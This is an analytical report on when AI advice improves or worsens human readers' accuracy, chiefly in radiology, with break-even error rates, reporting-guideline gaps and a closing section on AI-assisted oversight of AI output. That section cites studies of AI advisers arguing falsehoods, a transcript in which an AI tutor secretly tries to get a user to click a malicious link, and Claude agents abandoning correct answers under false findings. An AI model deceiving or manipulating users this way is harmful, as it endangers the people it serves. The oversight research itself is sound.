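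The published counts are also inconsistent. For the examinations the AI got wrong, the main table lists 148 correct answers out of 225 without AI, but the total numbers of answers for students and radiographers add up to 255. Pooling all the answers instead of averaging over examinations gives a loss of 9.3 points if the total is 225 and 1.5 points if it is 255. The break-even rate is then 59 or 90 percent, respectively. The significance tests were also calculated as if the AI was wrong on eight examinations instead of nine.

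Rainey and colleagues report that participants' accuracy changed significantly when the AI was right but not when it was wrong. Without AI, participants were right only 52 percent of the time, perhaps because 43 percent of them used a phone and only 3 percent used a diagnostic workstation.

The heat map allows a cleaner comparison because the answers before and after it were both scored by image. When the AI was right, accuracy was 49.2 percent both before and after participants saw the map. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell from 62.3 to 58.8 percent. With no gain and a loss of 3.5 points, the break-even error rate for the heat map alone is zero.

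### Why better readers need a more accurate AI

A reader who is usually right has little to gain from good advice and a lot to lose from bad advice. Berger and colleagues present a model that makes this precise. It uses three quantities:

- *p*, the reader's unaided accuracy
- *H*, how often the reader adopts correct advice that contradicts their answer
- *F*, how often the reader adopts wrong advice that contradicts their answer

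The model assumes that readers never change an answer that matches the AI's, and that they are as accurate on cases the AI gets wrong as on cases it gets right. When the AI is right, only a reader who was wrong can improve, so *g* = (1 − *p*) × *H*. When the AI is wrong, only a reader who was right can be misled, so *l* = *p* × *F*.

Across their ten datasets, people adopted correct opposing advice 34 percent of the time and wrong opposing advice 20 percent of the time. With those rates, the model gives:

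| Unaided accuracy | Gain | Loss | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 13.6 points | 12 points | 53% |
| 70% | 10.2 points | 14 points | 42% |
| 80% | 6.8 points | 16 points | 30% |
| 90% | 3.4 points | 18 points | 16% |

If readers couldn't tell good advice from bad at all, *H* and *F* would be equal and the break-even rate would be the reader's own error rate, so the AI would have to be more accurate than the reader to help. People in these datasets could sometimes tell the difference, so an AI slightly less accurate than the reader could still help.

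The weakest assumption is that human and AI errors are independent. In the PulmoFoundation trial, pathologists working without AI were right on 84.5 percent of the readings the AI got right and 28.3 percent of those it got wrong. Using their overall accuracy of 83.2 percent for both groups, with the same *H* and *F*, gives a break-even AI error rate of 26 percent. Using the separate figures gives 48 percent, because pathologists who tend to make the same errors as the AI have fewer correct answers to lose when it is wrong.

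### The gain and loss in ten datasets

Only four of the ten datasets are medical. The AI error rates below come from the accuracies that Berger and colleagues report.

| Task | People | Cases | AI error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma or harmless mole | 109 | 196 | 20% |
| Whether to biopsy a skin lesion | 20 | 24 | 17% |
| Bowel lesions, expert endoscopists | 10 | 504 | 21% |
| Bowel lesions, less experienced endoscopists | 11 | 504 | 21% |
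| Positive or negative beer reviews | 92 | 50 | 16% |
| Positive or negative book reviews | 91 | 50 | 16% |
| Genuine or fake hotel reviews | 80 | 319 | 13% |
| Real or faked videos | 304 | 54 | 22% |
| True or false headlines | 241 | 40 | 48% |
| Whether an offender will be rearrested | 271 | 1,983 | 33% |

The study compared people with and without AI advice, and also tested an arrangement in which a second unaided person breaks the tie when the first person and the AI disagree. When the AI was right, this arrangement was 15.9 points more accurate than unaided people and 10.4 points more accurate than people with advice, so advice raised accuracy by 5.5 points. When the AI was wrong, the arrangement was 17.2 points less accurate than unaided people and 11.9 points less accurate than people with advice, so advice lowered accuracy by 5.3 points. Based on these figures, the gains and losses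 from advice would balance if the AI were wrong 51 percent of the time, well above its average error rate of 23 percent.

The adoption rates suggest larger effects. Correct advice contradicted people in 21 percent of all cases and wrong advice in 13 percent. Combined with the adoption rates, these figures imply a gain of about 9 points, a loss of about 11 and a break-even rate of 45 percent. One likely reason for the difference is that rearrest predictions make up 62 percent of the cases and probably have a large influence on the first calculation. Another is that the researchers had to infer the adoption rates from group averages for four datasets, in which different people worked with and without AI.

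The averages also combine tasks with very different break-even rates. Without help, people were right on 88 percent of the book reviews, which gives a break-even rate of 19 percent in the model, just above the AI's 16 percent error rate. They were right on 51 percent of the hotel reviews, which gives a break-even rate of 62 percent.

Evidence from medicine partly supports the prediction that better readers benefit less. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers but experts not so much* describes a study in which a language model helped inexperienced readers of brain MRI scans most and expert neuroradiologists only marginally. The model was more accurate when experts described the scans to it, so less accurate AI output can't explain why they benefited less.

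In the study by Rainey and colleagues, however, qualified radiographers gained more than students from correct advice and lost less from wrong advice, even though their unaided accuracy was higher. Skilled readers may be better at telling which advice to follow, which would raise their break-even rate. Berger and colleagues found no consistent difference of this kind between strong and weak performers.

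### When a different AI changes the gain and the loss

The break-even rate is most useful if the gain and the loss stay about the same when the AI's error rate changes. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of human-AI Interaction on detection of malignant lung nodules*, tested two versions of an AI, one trained on the full data and the other on a tenth of it. Thirty radiologists and residents read 120 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with lung cancer. The researchers then split the readers into two equally accurate groups, and each group reread the X-rays with one of the versions, unaware that there were two.

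The area under the ROC curve rose from 0.77 to 0.82 with the more accurate AI and stayed at 0.75 with the less accurate one. RSNA's *High Accuracy AI Improves Lung Cancer Detection* (2023) gives each version's accuracy by X-ray difficulty, so the number of errors can be calculated.

| Difficulty | X-rays | Errors by the more accurate AI | Errors by the less accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 82 | 0 | 4 |
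| Intermediate | 20 | 3 | 11 |
| High | 18 | 11 | 13 |
| All | 120 | 14 (12%) | 28 (23%) |

Doubling the error rate eliminated the benefit, so the break-even rate for these readers was probably near 23 percent, although the area under the curve is not the same as accuracy. Almost four-fifths of the more accurate AI's errors were also on the hardest X-rays, where readers probably had few right answers to lose, while more than half of the less accurate AI's errors were on easier ones. In one case, a radiologist with 17 years of experience marked a 3 cm cancer, then changed the answer to normal because the less accurate AI had found nothing. The loss per error may therefore be larger with a less accurate AI, even if readers respond to it in the same way.

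Readers also changed their answer to match the better AI's suggestion in 67 percent of the cases where they could have, compared with 59 percent for the worse AI. They may not have trusted the better AI more, because more of its suggestions were right and good suggestions may be easier to accept. Lee and colleagues don't report the gain and the loss separately, so the study can't show how much each changed.

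According to RSNA, the lead researcher concluded that AI helps radiologists only when it performs at least as well as they do. In Berger and colleagues' model, that conclusion holds only if readers are no more likely to adopt correct advice than wrong advice.

A more recent experiment used two language models whose accuracy differed far more. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that ten readers interpreted 100 chest imaging cases with a model that was right on either 76 or 27 percent of them. RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap* adds that the readers first answered without the model and that the cases came from a teaching collection, so they were probably harder than routine ones. The more accurate model received descriptions written by radiologists, while the other interpreted the images itself, so the comparison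 does not isolate the effect of accuracy.

Neither account gives the gain or the loss for each model, but the study measured the effect of the models' explanations. Better explanations made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions (odds ratio 0.79) and more likely to accept wrong ones (odds ratio 1.71). Ratios of that size, applied to Berger and colleagues' averages, would raise *H* from 34 to about 40 percent and *F* from 20 to about 30 percent. For a reader who is right 70 percent of the time, the break-even rate would fall from 42 to 36 percent. The tasks differed, so this is a rough illustration, but it shows how a more persuasive AI may need to be more accurate.

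The format of the advice matters too. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports that radiologists in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues were most accurate overall when GPT-4 explained its reasoning step by step. A vendor may therefore change the break-even rate by changing how its software presents results, even if the model stays the same.

### When advice changes how much people investigate

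Considering advice takes time, even if the reader rejects it. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (1989), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, show that this lost time alone can make a good aid harmful. In their example, a person is right 60 percent of the time and the aid 70 percent. The person accepts half of the aid's suggestions, whether or not they are right. After rejecting one, the person has less time to decide and is right only 40 percent of the time. Together, the person and the aid are right 55 percent of the time, less often than either alone.

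In this example, correct advice raises accuracy by 10 points and wrong advice lowers it by 40, so the break-even error rate is 20 percent. The aid is wrong 30 percent of the time, so it lowers accuracy overall. If the person instead accepts 70 percent of the right suggestions and 30 percent of the wrong ones, correct advice raises accuracy by 22 points and wrong advice lowers it by 32. The break-even rate rises to 41 percent and accuracy rises to 66 percent, which is better than the person alone but still worse than the aid alone. Lehner and colleagues therefore recommend teaching people when an aid is likely to be wrong.

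Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, analyze a fully rational person who knows how reliable an AI's advice is and, after seeing it, decides how much more information to gather, at a cost. They prove that the advice can't make decisions worse on average when there are only two possibilities, such as disease or no disease, but it can when there are three or more.

Their main example is a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient.

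| Patient | Share of patients | Value of treating |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 30% | 1 |
| Treatment would be harmful | 60% | −3 |
| Severe illness | 10% | 3 |

Without AI, the doctor orders tests, and the average value of the decisions is 0.364 per patient, where not treating has a value of zero. If an AI identifies every severe case without error, the doctor treats those patients, but further tests no longer seem worthwhile for the rest, so they go untreated. The average value falls 17.6 percent, to 0.300, because the untreated group includes low-risk patients who would have benefited from treatment.

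The doctor is better off once the saved effort is counted, but the patients are worse off on average. The AI was never wrong, so lowering its error rate could not solve the problem. Chen and colleagues also prove that whenever such harmful advice exists, advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that first worsens decisions and then improves them. An AI can therefore have more than one break-even point. The theory assumes that people weigh costs and probabilities perfectly, and the example is invented, but investigators can test for the effect by recording how many tests readers order and how long they spend on each case.

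### Uncertainty in the break-even rate

The break-even rate is a ratio, and the loss used to calculate it is usually estimated from few cases. Investigators can find the rate's confidence interval with Fieller's method. They calculate the average change in accuracy, and a confidence interval for that change, at every possible AI error rate. The error rates at which the interval for the change includes zero form the confidence interval for the break-even rate.

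In the earlier example with a gain of 10 points (standard error 2) and a loss of 12 (standard error 8), the break-even rate is 45 percent. Its 95 percent interval runs from 24 to 100 percent, because the data are consistent with a loss of zero. With *k* = 3, the estimate is 22 percent and the interval starts at 9 percent. A cautious hospital should use the lower end of the interval. The calculation treats the gain and the loss as independent, but they come from the same readers, so a bootstrap that recalculates both in each resample is safer.

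### Which error rate to compare it with

A hospital should compare the break-even rate with the AI's error rate on its own cases, not with the rate in the vendor's test or in an error-enriched study. The local rate is also uncertain. If a hospital finds five errors in 200 of its own cases, the estimated rate is 2.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.8 to 5.7 percent. Because that interval includes 5.3 percent, the sample isn't enough to show that the AI's error rate is below a break-even rate of 5.3 percent.

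The AI can also do net harm to one group of patients even when its overall error rate is acceptable. In the example with a gain of 5 points and a loss of 30, suppose the AI is wrong on 4 percent of standard X-rays and 20 percent of bedside X-rays, which make up a tenth of the total. The overall error rate is 5.6 percent, well below the break-even rate of 14.3 percent, and average accuracy rises by 3 points. But accuracy on bedside X-rays falls by 2 points, so the hospital would do better to switch the AI off for them.

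This works only for groups that staff can identify in advance, such as patients scanned on a certain machine. A hospital can't switch the AI off for the patients whose cancers it will miss. The gain and the loss may also differ between groups, so a study should measure both in each group that has enough cases.

### Whether breaking even is enough

At the break-even rate in the same example, about 43 of every 1,000 patients get a correct diagnosis because of the AI, and another 43 get a wrong one because of it. Average accuracy is unchanged, but the second group would have been better off without the AI. One can object that a hospital shouldn't harm some patients to help others, and that an error it introduces is worse than one it fails to prevent.

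The usual defense of using such an AI is that nobody knows beforehand who will gain and who will lose, so an AI that helps on average improves every patient's chances. At an error rate of 5 percent, the AI in the example would correct the diagnoses of about 48 patients per 1,000 and cause wrong diagnoses for 15 who would otherwise have been diagnosed correctly. Rejecting it to protect the 15 would leave the 48 misdiagnosed.

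That defense is reasonable when the risk is spread evenly, but not when the errors are concentrated among people with a rare disease or an unusual scan, because their chances get worse while other people's improve. To address this, a hospital can require the AI's error rate to stay below the break-even rate in each group the hospital can identify, and choose a *k* above 1 if it considers introduced errors worse than uncorrected ones. It should also leave a margin for the cost of the software and the time readers spend on it.

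Break-even compares showing people the AI's advice only with having no AI, so an AI that does better than break-even may still be more useful if used another way. In the ten datasets, having a second unaided person settle disagreements between the AI and the first person was about 4.5 points more accurate overall than showing people the AI's advice. It required a second person in 20 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the task. When the AI was wrong, however, this method was 17.2 points less accurate than unaided people, while showing the advice was 5.3 points less accurate.

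## Reporting the results and judging a published study

A hospital can calculate a break-even rate only if a study reports the gain and the loss, or the counts behind them. None of the four documents below specifically recommends splitting readers' results by whether the AI was right.

| Document | Studies covered | Readers' results split by AI correctness | Analysis of AI errors |
|---|---|---|---|
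| FDA guidance (2022) | Reader studies of radiology detection software | Not requested | Not requested |
| STARD-AI (2025) | Diagnostic accuracy studies | Not requested | Requested only if done |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early use on real patients | Not requested, but asks how often users agree with the AI | Requested |
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Randomized trials | Not requested | Requested, or a reason for its absence |

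### What the rules and guidelines ask for

The FDA recommends that companies report readers' overall results and "stratified performance by relevant confounders or effect modifiers". An effect modifier is anything that changes how much the AI helps or harms, which surely includes whether the AI is right. But the guidance's examples are features of the lesion, the patient and the scanner, so a company can follow the recommendation without separating the cases the AI got right from those it got wrong.

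The guidance accompanies a binding regulation. For software that analyzes mammograms, breast ultrasound, or X-rays for lung nodules or tooth decay, companies must show that it improves readers' performance. A better average may be enough to meet this requirement. Under the guidance, companies should also submit the data behind their analysis, so the agency may be able to calculate a loss that the public never sees. The guidance doesn't cover software that suggests a diagnosis or flags urgent cases.

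*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) covers studies that compare a test with a reference standard. Under item 23 of its checklist, studies should report details of "any performance error analysis", but only "if undertaken". Under item 30, they should include a table of the test's results against the reference standard. If the test is the AI alone, this table shows the AI's errors but not what readers did. If the test is a reader using the AI, the table shows the readers' errors without showing whether the AI was wrong.

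DECIDE-AI, published by Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) as *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, comes closest to covering the split. They wrote it for small studies in live care, where decisions affect patients, so it doesn't apply to reader studies of archived cases. Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues (2025) reproduce the checklist in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* Item 12 covers how often users agreed with the AI and "users changing their mind based on the AI system's recommendations". Item 13 covers significant errors, their frequency and possible effects on care.

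A study could satisfy both items by reporting that users agreed with the AI in 90 percent of cases and that the AI was wrong in 6 percent. Readers still wouldn't know whether users agreed with the AI when it was wrong. A comparison group without AI is also optional, so the study may not include any unaided answers.

*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) sets out CONSORT-AI, which applies to randomized trials. Under item 19, investigators should report the results of any analysis of performance errors or, if none was planned or done, "explain why not". They decide what counts as an error, and they can comply by listing the AI's mistakes without reporting how clinicians responded to them. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* has since updated the general guideline that CONSORT-AI extends, but the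 AI items are still tied to the 2010 version.

### The smallest useful results table

For a yes-or-no diagnosis, sixteen counts are enough to recalculate nearly every measure in the earlier sections. The table below splits the earlier invented example of 200 readings by disease, assuming ten readers each interpreted 20 cases. The last four columns give each reader's unaided answer first, then the aided one.

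| Reference standard | AI output | Distinct cases | Readers | Right, right | Right, wrong | Wrong, right | Wrong, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | Disease | 7 | 10 | 42 | 1 | 12 | 15 |
| Disease | No disease | 2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| No disease | No disease | 9 | 10 | 66 | 1 | 8 | 15 |
| No disease | Disease | 2 | 10 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

On cases where the AI missed disease, readers were right 11 times out of 20 without AI and 6 times with it, a loss of 25 percentage points. On cases where it raised a false alarm, they were right 9 times out of 20 both with and without AI. The pooled loss of 12.5 points calculated earlier describes neither group. The 25-point loss also comes from only two cases, as the column of distinct cases shows.

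Some studies need small changes to this table. If there are more than two possible diagnoses, investigators should also count how many wrong aided answers matched the AI's. If the AI sometimes gives no result, those cases need their own rows. If different people did the aided and unaided readings, the answers can't be paired, but the study can still report the number of correct answers in each condition for all four rows.

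The table isn't enough to calculate a confidence interval, because it doesn't show which readings came from the same case or the same reader. That takes a file with one row per reading, containing:

- anonymous codes for the case and the reader
- the reference diagnosis and the AI output as displayed
- the reading condition and its place in the session
- the reader's answer

Such a file needs no images, so it raises fewer privacy concerns than sharing the scans.

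*Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis that lacked these data. It pooled seven studies in which radiologists looked for lung nodules on CT scans with and without AI. Sensitivity was 1.39 times as high with AI (95 percent confidence interval 1.08 to 1.79). The same readers interpreted the same scans in both conditions, but none of the studies published the paired answers, so Singh and colleagues warn that their confidence intervals are probably too narrow. They couldn't pool false alarms because four of the five studies that counted them gave no standard deviations.

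### What average results reveal

When a study reports only averages, anyone who knows how often the AI was wrong can still calculate limits on the loss. For example, in *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging*, five readers interpreted MRI scans of 170 cases with a stroke and 80 without. With AI, the average reader found 154 of the strokes, up from 127, and correctly cleared 67 of the other cases, down from 71. Overall accuracy rose from 79 to 88 percent.

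The AI alone had a sensitivity of 94.1 percent and a specificity of 50.0 percent, so it missed 10 strokes and raised 40 false alarms. The main results don't show how readers did on the 50 cases the AI got wrong.

Suppose that only overall accuracy and the AI's error rate were known. With AI, the average reader was right on 221 cases, but the AI was right on only 200. At least 21 of the reader's correct answers must therefore have come from the 50 cases the AI got wrong, which makes aided accuracy on those cases at least 42 percent. Unaided accuracy on them could have been as high as 100 percent, so the loss was at most 58 points. In general, if *U* is overall unaided accuracy, *A* is overall aided accuracy and *e* is the AI error rate:

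largest possible loss = min(1, *U* ÷ *e*) − max(0, (*A* − 1 + *e*) ÷ *e*)

The second term is above zero only when readers using the AI are more accurate than the AI. If they aren't, and the AI's error rate is lower than unaided readers' accuracy, the averages can't rule out a loss of 100 percentage points.

Separate figures for sensitivity and specificity narrow the limits, and two plausible assumptions narrow them further. A negative loss means that readers improved.

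| Information used | Loss on 10 missed strokes | Loss on 40 false alarms | Loss on all 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy and AI error rate | – | – | −100 to 58 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity of readers and AI | −100 to 100 | −23 to 33 | −38 to 46 |
| Also assuming correct AI output did no net harm | −100 to 100 | 10 to 33 | −12 to 46 |
| Also assuming AI-incorrect cases were no easier than the rest for unaided readers | −100 to 75 | 10 to 21 | −12 to 32 |

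If both assumptions hold, readers lost between 10 and 21 percentage points of accuracy on the AI's 40 false alarms. The average reader wrongly called four more stroke-free cases positive with AI than without it. If correct AI output did no net harm, that reader must have lost at least four right answers on the false alarms, or 10 points. The second assumption caps the loss at 21 points, because it means that unaided readers would have cleared at most 35.5 of the 40 cases, and aided readers must have cleared at least 27.

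The averages show almost nothing about the strokes that the AI missed. Readers found 27 more strokes with AI, and they could have done so even while missing all 10 that the AI missed. This problem is usual with an accurate AI, because the fewer errors it makes, the less the average shows about them.

These limits apply only to the cases and readers in the study and don't account for sampling error, so the loss on other cases could fall outside them. They also can't be used to work out how many correct answers readers abandoned. Anyone who needs that number has to look in the supplementary files or ask the investigators.

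### How often studies leave out the split

Some fields may have no study designed to measure the effect of wrong advice. Merola, Sosa-Valencia and colleagues reviewed 31 studies of AI for growths beneath the lining of the digestive tract in *Artificial Intelligence in Endoscopic Ultrasonography for Gastrointestinal Subepithelial Lesions* (2026). None was designed to test whether a wrong AI recommendation can overturn a correct human reading. The reader studies mainly measured accuracy before and after AI assistance. Merola and colleagues want future trials to report what readers do when they disagree with the AI and what happens when its advice is wrong. Their search was not exhaustive, and studies designed for other purposes may still contain usable data.

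In other studies, clinicians never use the AI. Saraf, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, compared software for grading prostate cancer with 11 pathologists who worked without it. The software's grade differed from the reference standard on 52 of 109 cancerous slides, and it more often graded too high than too low. The software is meant to assist pathologists, but the comparison can't show how many of them would have accepted those grades.

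Partial reporting is also common among the studies covered earlier. Neither the GPT-4 experiment by Spitzer and colleagues nor the sepsis experiment reported the accuracy figures needed to calculate a loss. *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* reports how often readers followed the AI's errors, but its percentages for misses and false alarms add up to only 90 percent of those errors. A table of counts would account for the remaining 10 percent.

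Reviews of reporting in randomized trials measure more broadly whether a paper discusses AI errors at all. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, checked 74 reports, nearly all on language models, against CONSORT-AI. Only 27 (36.5 percent) fully met the item on performance errors. The test was strict because reports that analyzed errors also had to discuss the implications and ways to reduce the risk. *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* found the same weakness across 35 trials.

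A trial can score high on reporting overall and still cover errors poorly. In *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, the median trial met 90 percent of CONSORT-AI, yet some AI-specific items were consistently missing. Only 3 of the 52 journals that published the trials endorsed or required the guideline. In the glaucoma review by Leonard-Hawkhead and colleagues, 19 studies met an average of 85 percent of DECIDE-AI's general items but 30 percent of its AI-specific ones. About half of those studies came out before the checklist existed, which partly explains their low scores.

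None of these reviews counted how many reader studies report accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. A trial could meet the CONSORT-AI item without reporting this split, so studies probably leave it out more often than the reviews' figures suggest.

### Whether regulators should require it

Regulators and journals could require every reader study to report its results separately for cases the AI got right and cases it got wrong, or they could require developers to run trials with enough AI errors to measure the loss in accuracy precisely. Most of the objections apply only to the second requirement.

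Cost is the most obvious obstacle to measuring this loss. In the earlier planning example, a study with ten readers needed 1,575 cases, which is a heavy burden for a small company and hard to justify for software whose errors do little harm. But reporting readers' accuracy separately for cases the AI got right and wrong takes almost no extra work, because any study that compares readers with and without AI and scores the AI's output already has the data.

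Some experts similarly complained that DECIDE-AI included too much to report in one paper. Vasey and colleagues replied that the guideline promotes transparent reporting and doesn't require every analysis. Investigators can state that they didn't do one and explain why, and can put details in supplementary files. This flexibility is reasonable when an analysis would need new data, but it is a poor excuse for leaving out a table of existing results.

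Trials that use sham AI are open to the objection that they deceive clinicians, but investigators can avoid this by studying a real AI's errors. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* used a real AI and compared second readers' decisions according to whether the first opinion was right. This comparison also made the result more useful to the developer. Final accuracy was lower with AI as first reader than with a human (80.8 versus 85.0 percent), but second readers readily challenged the AI's errors, so the AI's threshold was the more likely problem.

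The objection that these trials use artificial error rates is harder to answer. Sánchez warns against applying the Dratsch figures directly to practice, and reweighting the results to match real error rates can't correct for readers who behave differently when errors are common. A regulator that treated the accuracy loss in such a trial as a forecast of the loss in practice could reject useful software.

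A trial with extra AI errors can still show whether readers can catch them and whether a new display or warning helps. The FDA accepts a "stress test", which adds cases that are unusually challenging for clinicians, although it advises against choosing cases by how the AI performed. Because people and AI often fail on the same cases, a stress test will probably contain more AI errors than a routine sample. However, it will miss the errors that matter most to a skilled reader, those on cases that people find easy.

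Developers might also object that a split based on three or four errors could make a good product look dangerous by chance. Regulators could require every study to report the counts and a confidence interval for AI-incorrect cases, without requiring enough cases for a significance test. The FDA doesn't generally expect other subgroups to be large enough for such a test. Regulators could reserve larger trials for software whose errors could cause serious harm, such as a missed stroke, and for products where the first interval is too wide to rule out a large loss of accuracy.

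## What the method offers people who check AI output with AI help

AI companies pay people to grade their models' answers, and use the grades to train and test the models. As the answers get harder to judge, raters increasingly work with an AI assistant that finds evidence, criticizes the answer or judges it. AI researchers call this scalable or amplified oversight. The rater is in much the same position as a radiologist using diagnostic AI, and a rise in average accuracy can hide a loss of accuracy on the cases where the assistant is wrong.

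CriticGPT, a 2024 language model that pointed out bugs in code, was an early assistant of this kind. It outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025, *Human-AI Complementarity*). Some newer studies report raters' accuracy separately for cases where the assistant was right and cases where it was wrong, so readers can calculate how much accuracy raters gained in the first and lost in the second.

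### Evidence or verdicts

Jain and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, asked online raters whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. The reference standard was the majority view of three raters trained in fact-checking. The AI assistant, also a Gemini model, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict.

The assistant was right on 87.7 percent of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1 percent for unaided raters. The investigators therefore concentrated on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, of which it got only 60.5 percent right. Ten groups, averaging 72 people, each saw a different selection of its output or none.

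| What raters saw | Accuracy when the verdict was right | Accuracy when the verdict was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |

The 45 percent figure follows from the other published numbers. Adding the reasoning and verdicts raised the gain from 8 to about 15 points but also caused a loss of about 16.5 points. Overall accuracy was still 2.5 points higher than without AI, so a reader who saw only the average would have seen a slight benefit.

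Showing evidence without a verdict looks safer partly because of how the study labeled its cases. The study counted a sentence as AI-incorrect if the assistant's verdict was wrong, but raters shown only the evidence never saw that verdict, and the quotations they saw may have been accurate. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

The results also don't show clearly which formats are harmful. A wrong verdict shown with a confidence score significantly lowered accuracy (p = 0.042), but the largest non-significant drop was nearly the same size (0.34 versus 0.36 on the log-odds scale). The analysis allowed for differences among raters but not among sentences, so its p-values are probably too small.

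Wrong verdicts still lowered raters' accuracy when they were offered a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80 percent accuracy. Practice made the assistant less useful. In a later round, the more experienced pool of raters judged 82.7 percent of all sentences correctly without help, and evidence no longer helped. On the low-confidence sentences, the assistant's full output lowered their accuracy from 74.1 to 70.0 percent. This fits the earlier model, in which better readers need a more accurate AI.

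AI verdicts can still help when people can check them quickly. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students checked debt-collection cases against seven legal requirements. Students with an assistant that quoted the court files were 5.3 points more accurate and about 26 percent faster. They caught most of its mistakes, and they lost less accuracy in total from its wrong recommendations than they gained from its correct ones. But the assistant was wrong on only 2 to 13 percent of cases, depending on the requirement, so small total losses don't show that each error did little harm. The students were also checking legal filings, not another AI's output.

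### Following a wrong answer without losing a right one

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested raters on knowledge questions, fact-checking, long documents and transcripts of AI systems that might be deceiving someone. For 122 questions on which the model GPT-5-mini had low confidence, one group of raters saw the model's two most likely answers with brief explanations, and another group worked alone.

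| | Unaided | Aided | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | Gain: 17.4 points |
| AI wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | Loss: −5.3 points (not significant) |

When the model was wrong, raters adopted a suggestion 61 percent of the time, which Xu and colleagues interpret as over-reliance. As with clinicians, that rate alone doesn't show a loss of accuracy, and these raters did slightly better than unaided ones.

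The grouping may hide a loss, however. Raters who adopted a suggestion on the "AI wrong" questions were right 22 percent of the time, so one of the two suggestions must sometimes have been correct. Xu and colleagues also looked separately at the questions where neither suggestion was right, drawn from the full set of 191 low-confidence questions. The majority of aided raters was right on 18 of these, but wrong on 15 that the unaided majority had got right. The net effect could be anything from 3 questions gained to 15 lost, depending on how many of the 18 the unaided majority had also got right.

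A different kind of help produced only wrong final answers on the low-confidence deception transcripts, although unaided raters had got some of them right. GPT-5-mini split each task into smaller questions, passed the ones it was unsure about to a rater and combined the answers. In one transcript, an AI tutor secretly tried to get a user to click a malicious link. For that transcript, GPT-5-mini wrote ten questions about gardening and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

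### One adviser or a debate

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19 before and after a conversation with AI. In 448 sessions, a single adviser argued for a randomly chosen side, true or false. The published counts give these results:

| | Before | After | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser argued for the truth (218 sessions) | 61.9% | 83.9% | Gain: 22.0 points |
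| Adviser argued for a falsehood (230 sessions) | 60.9% | 37.4% | Loss: 23.5 points |

Average accuracy fell only slightly, from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. But when the adviser wrongly contradicted people's initially correct answers, they abandoned 71 of 140, or 51 percent. Some of those changes might have happened anyway, since people also abandoned 14 of 135 correct answers when the adviser agreed with them. The adviser's task was to persuade, so the loss may be larger than an unintentional error would cause.

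In another 448 sessions, two AI debaters argued opposite sides, and accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent. One debater is always right, so investigators can't divide these sessions into AI-correct and AI-incorrect cases, but they can still count how often people switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Among people with mainstream views on COVID-19, this happened in 8.6 percent of debate sessions, compared with 22.9 percent of sessions with a single adviser.

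Debate's advantage depends on how often the single adviser is wrong, which was about half the time in this experiment. If the adviser were wrong in 10 percent of sessions and people responded the same way, the adviser would raise accuracy by about 17 points, compared with 7 for debate. Debate would do better only if the adviser were wrong more than about a third of the time.

The same caution applies to a newer experiment with 507 people, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026). Debate raised accuracy on unfamiliar scientific topics from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while accuracy with a single adviser fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The adviser again argued for both true and false statements, so the average could hide large effects in opposite directions. The two groups also started at different levels of accuracy and,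 judging from the percentages, had only about 90 and 80 people, so the 9-point gap in final accuracy could be due to chance.

### When the checker is an AI

Companies also use AI systems to check other AI systems, and these checkers can abandon correct answers too. Roy and colleagues had agents built on four of Anthropic's Claude models answer 20 yes-or-no questions about medical images. The agents then received a false finding, either from an image-analysis tool or in a statement attributed to a radiologist, and answered again.

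| Model | Right first answers | Given up after the tool's false finding | Given up after the "radiologist's" false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 15 (83%) | 16 (89%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 6 (43%) | 12 (86%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 3 (20%) | 13 (87%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 1 (8%) | 10 (77%) |

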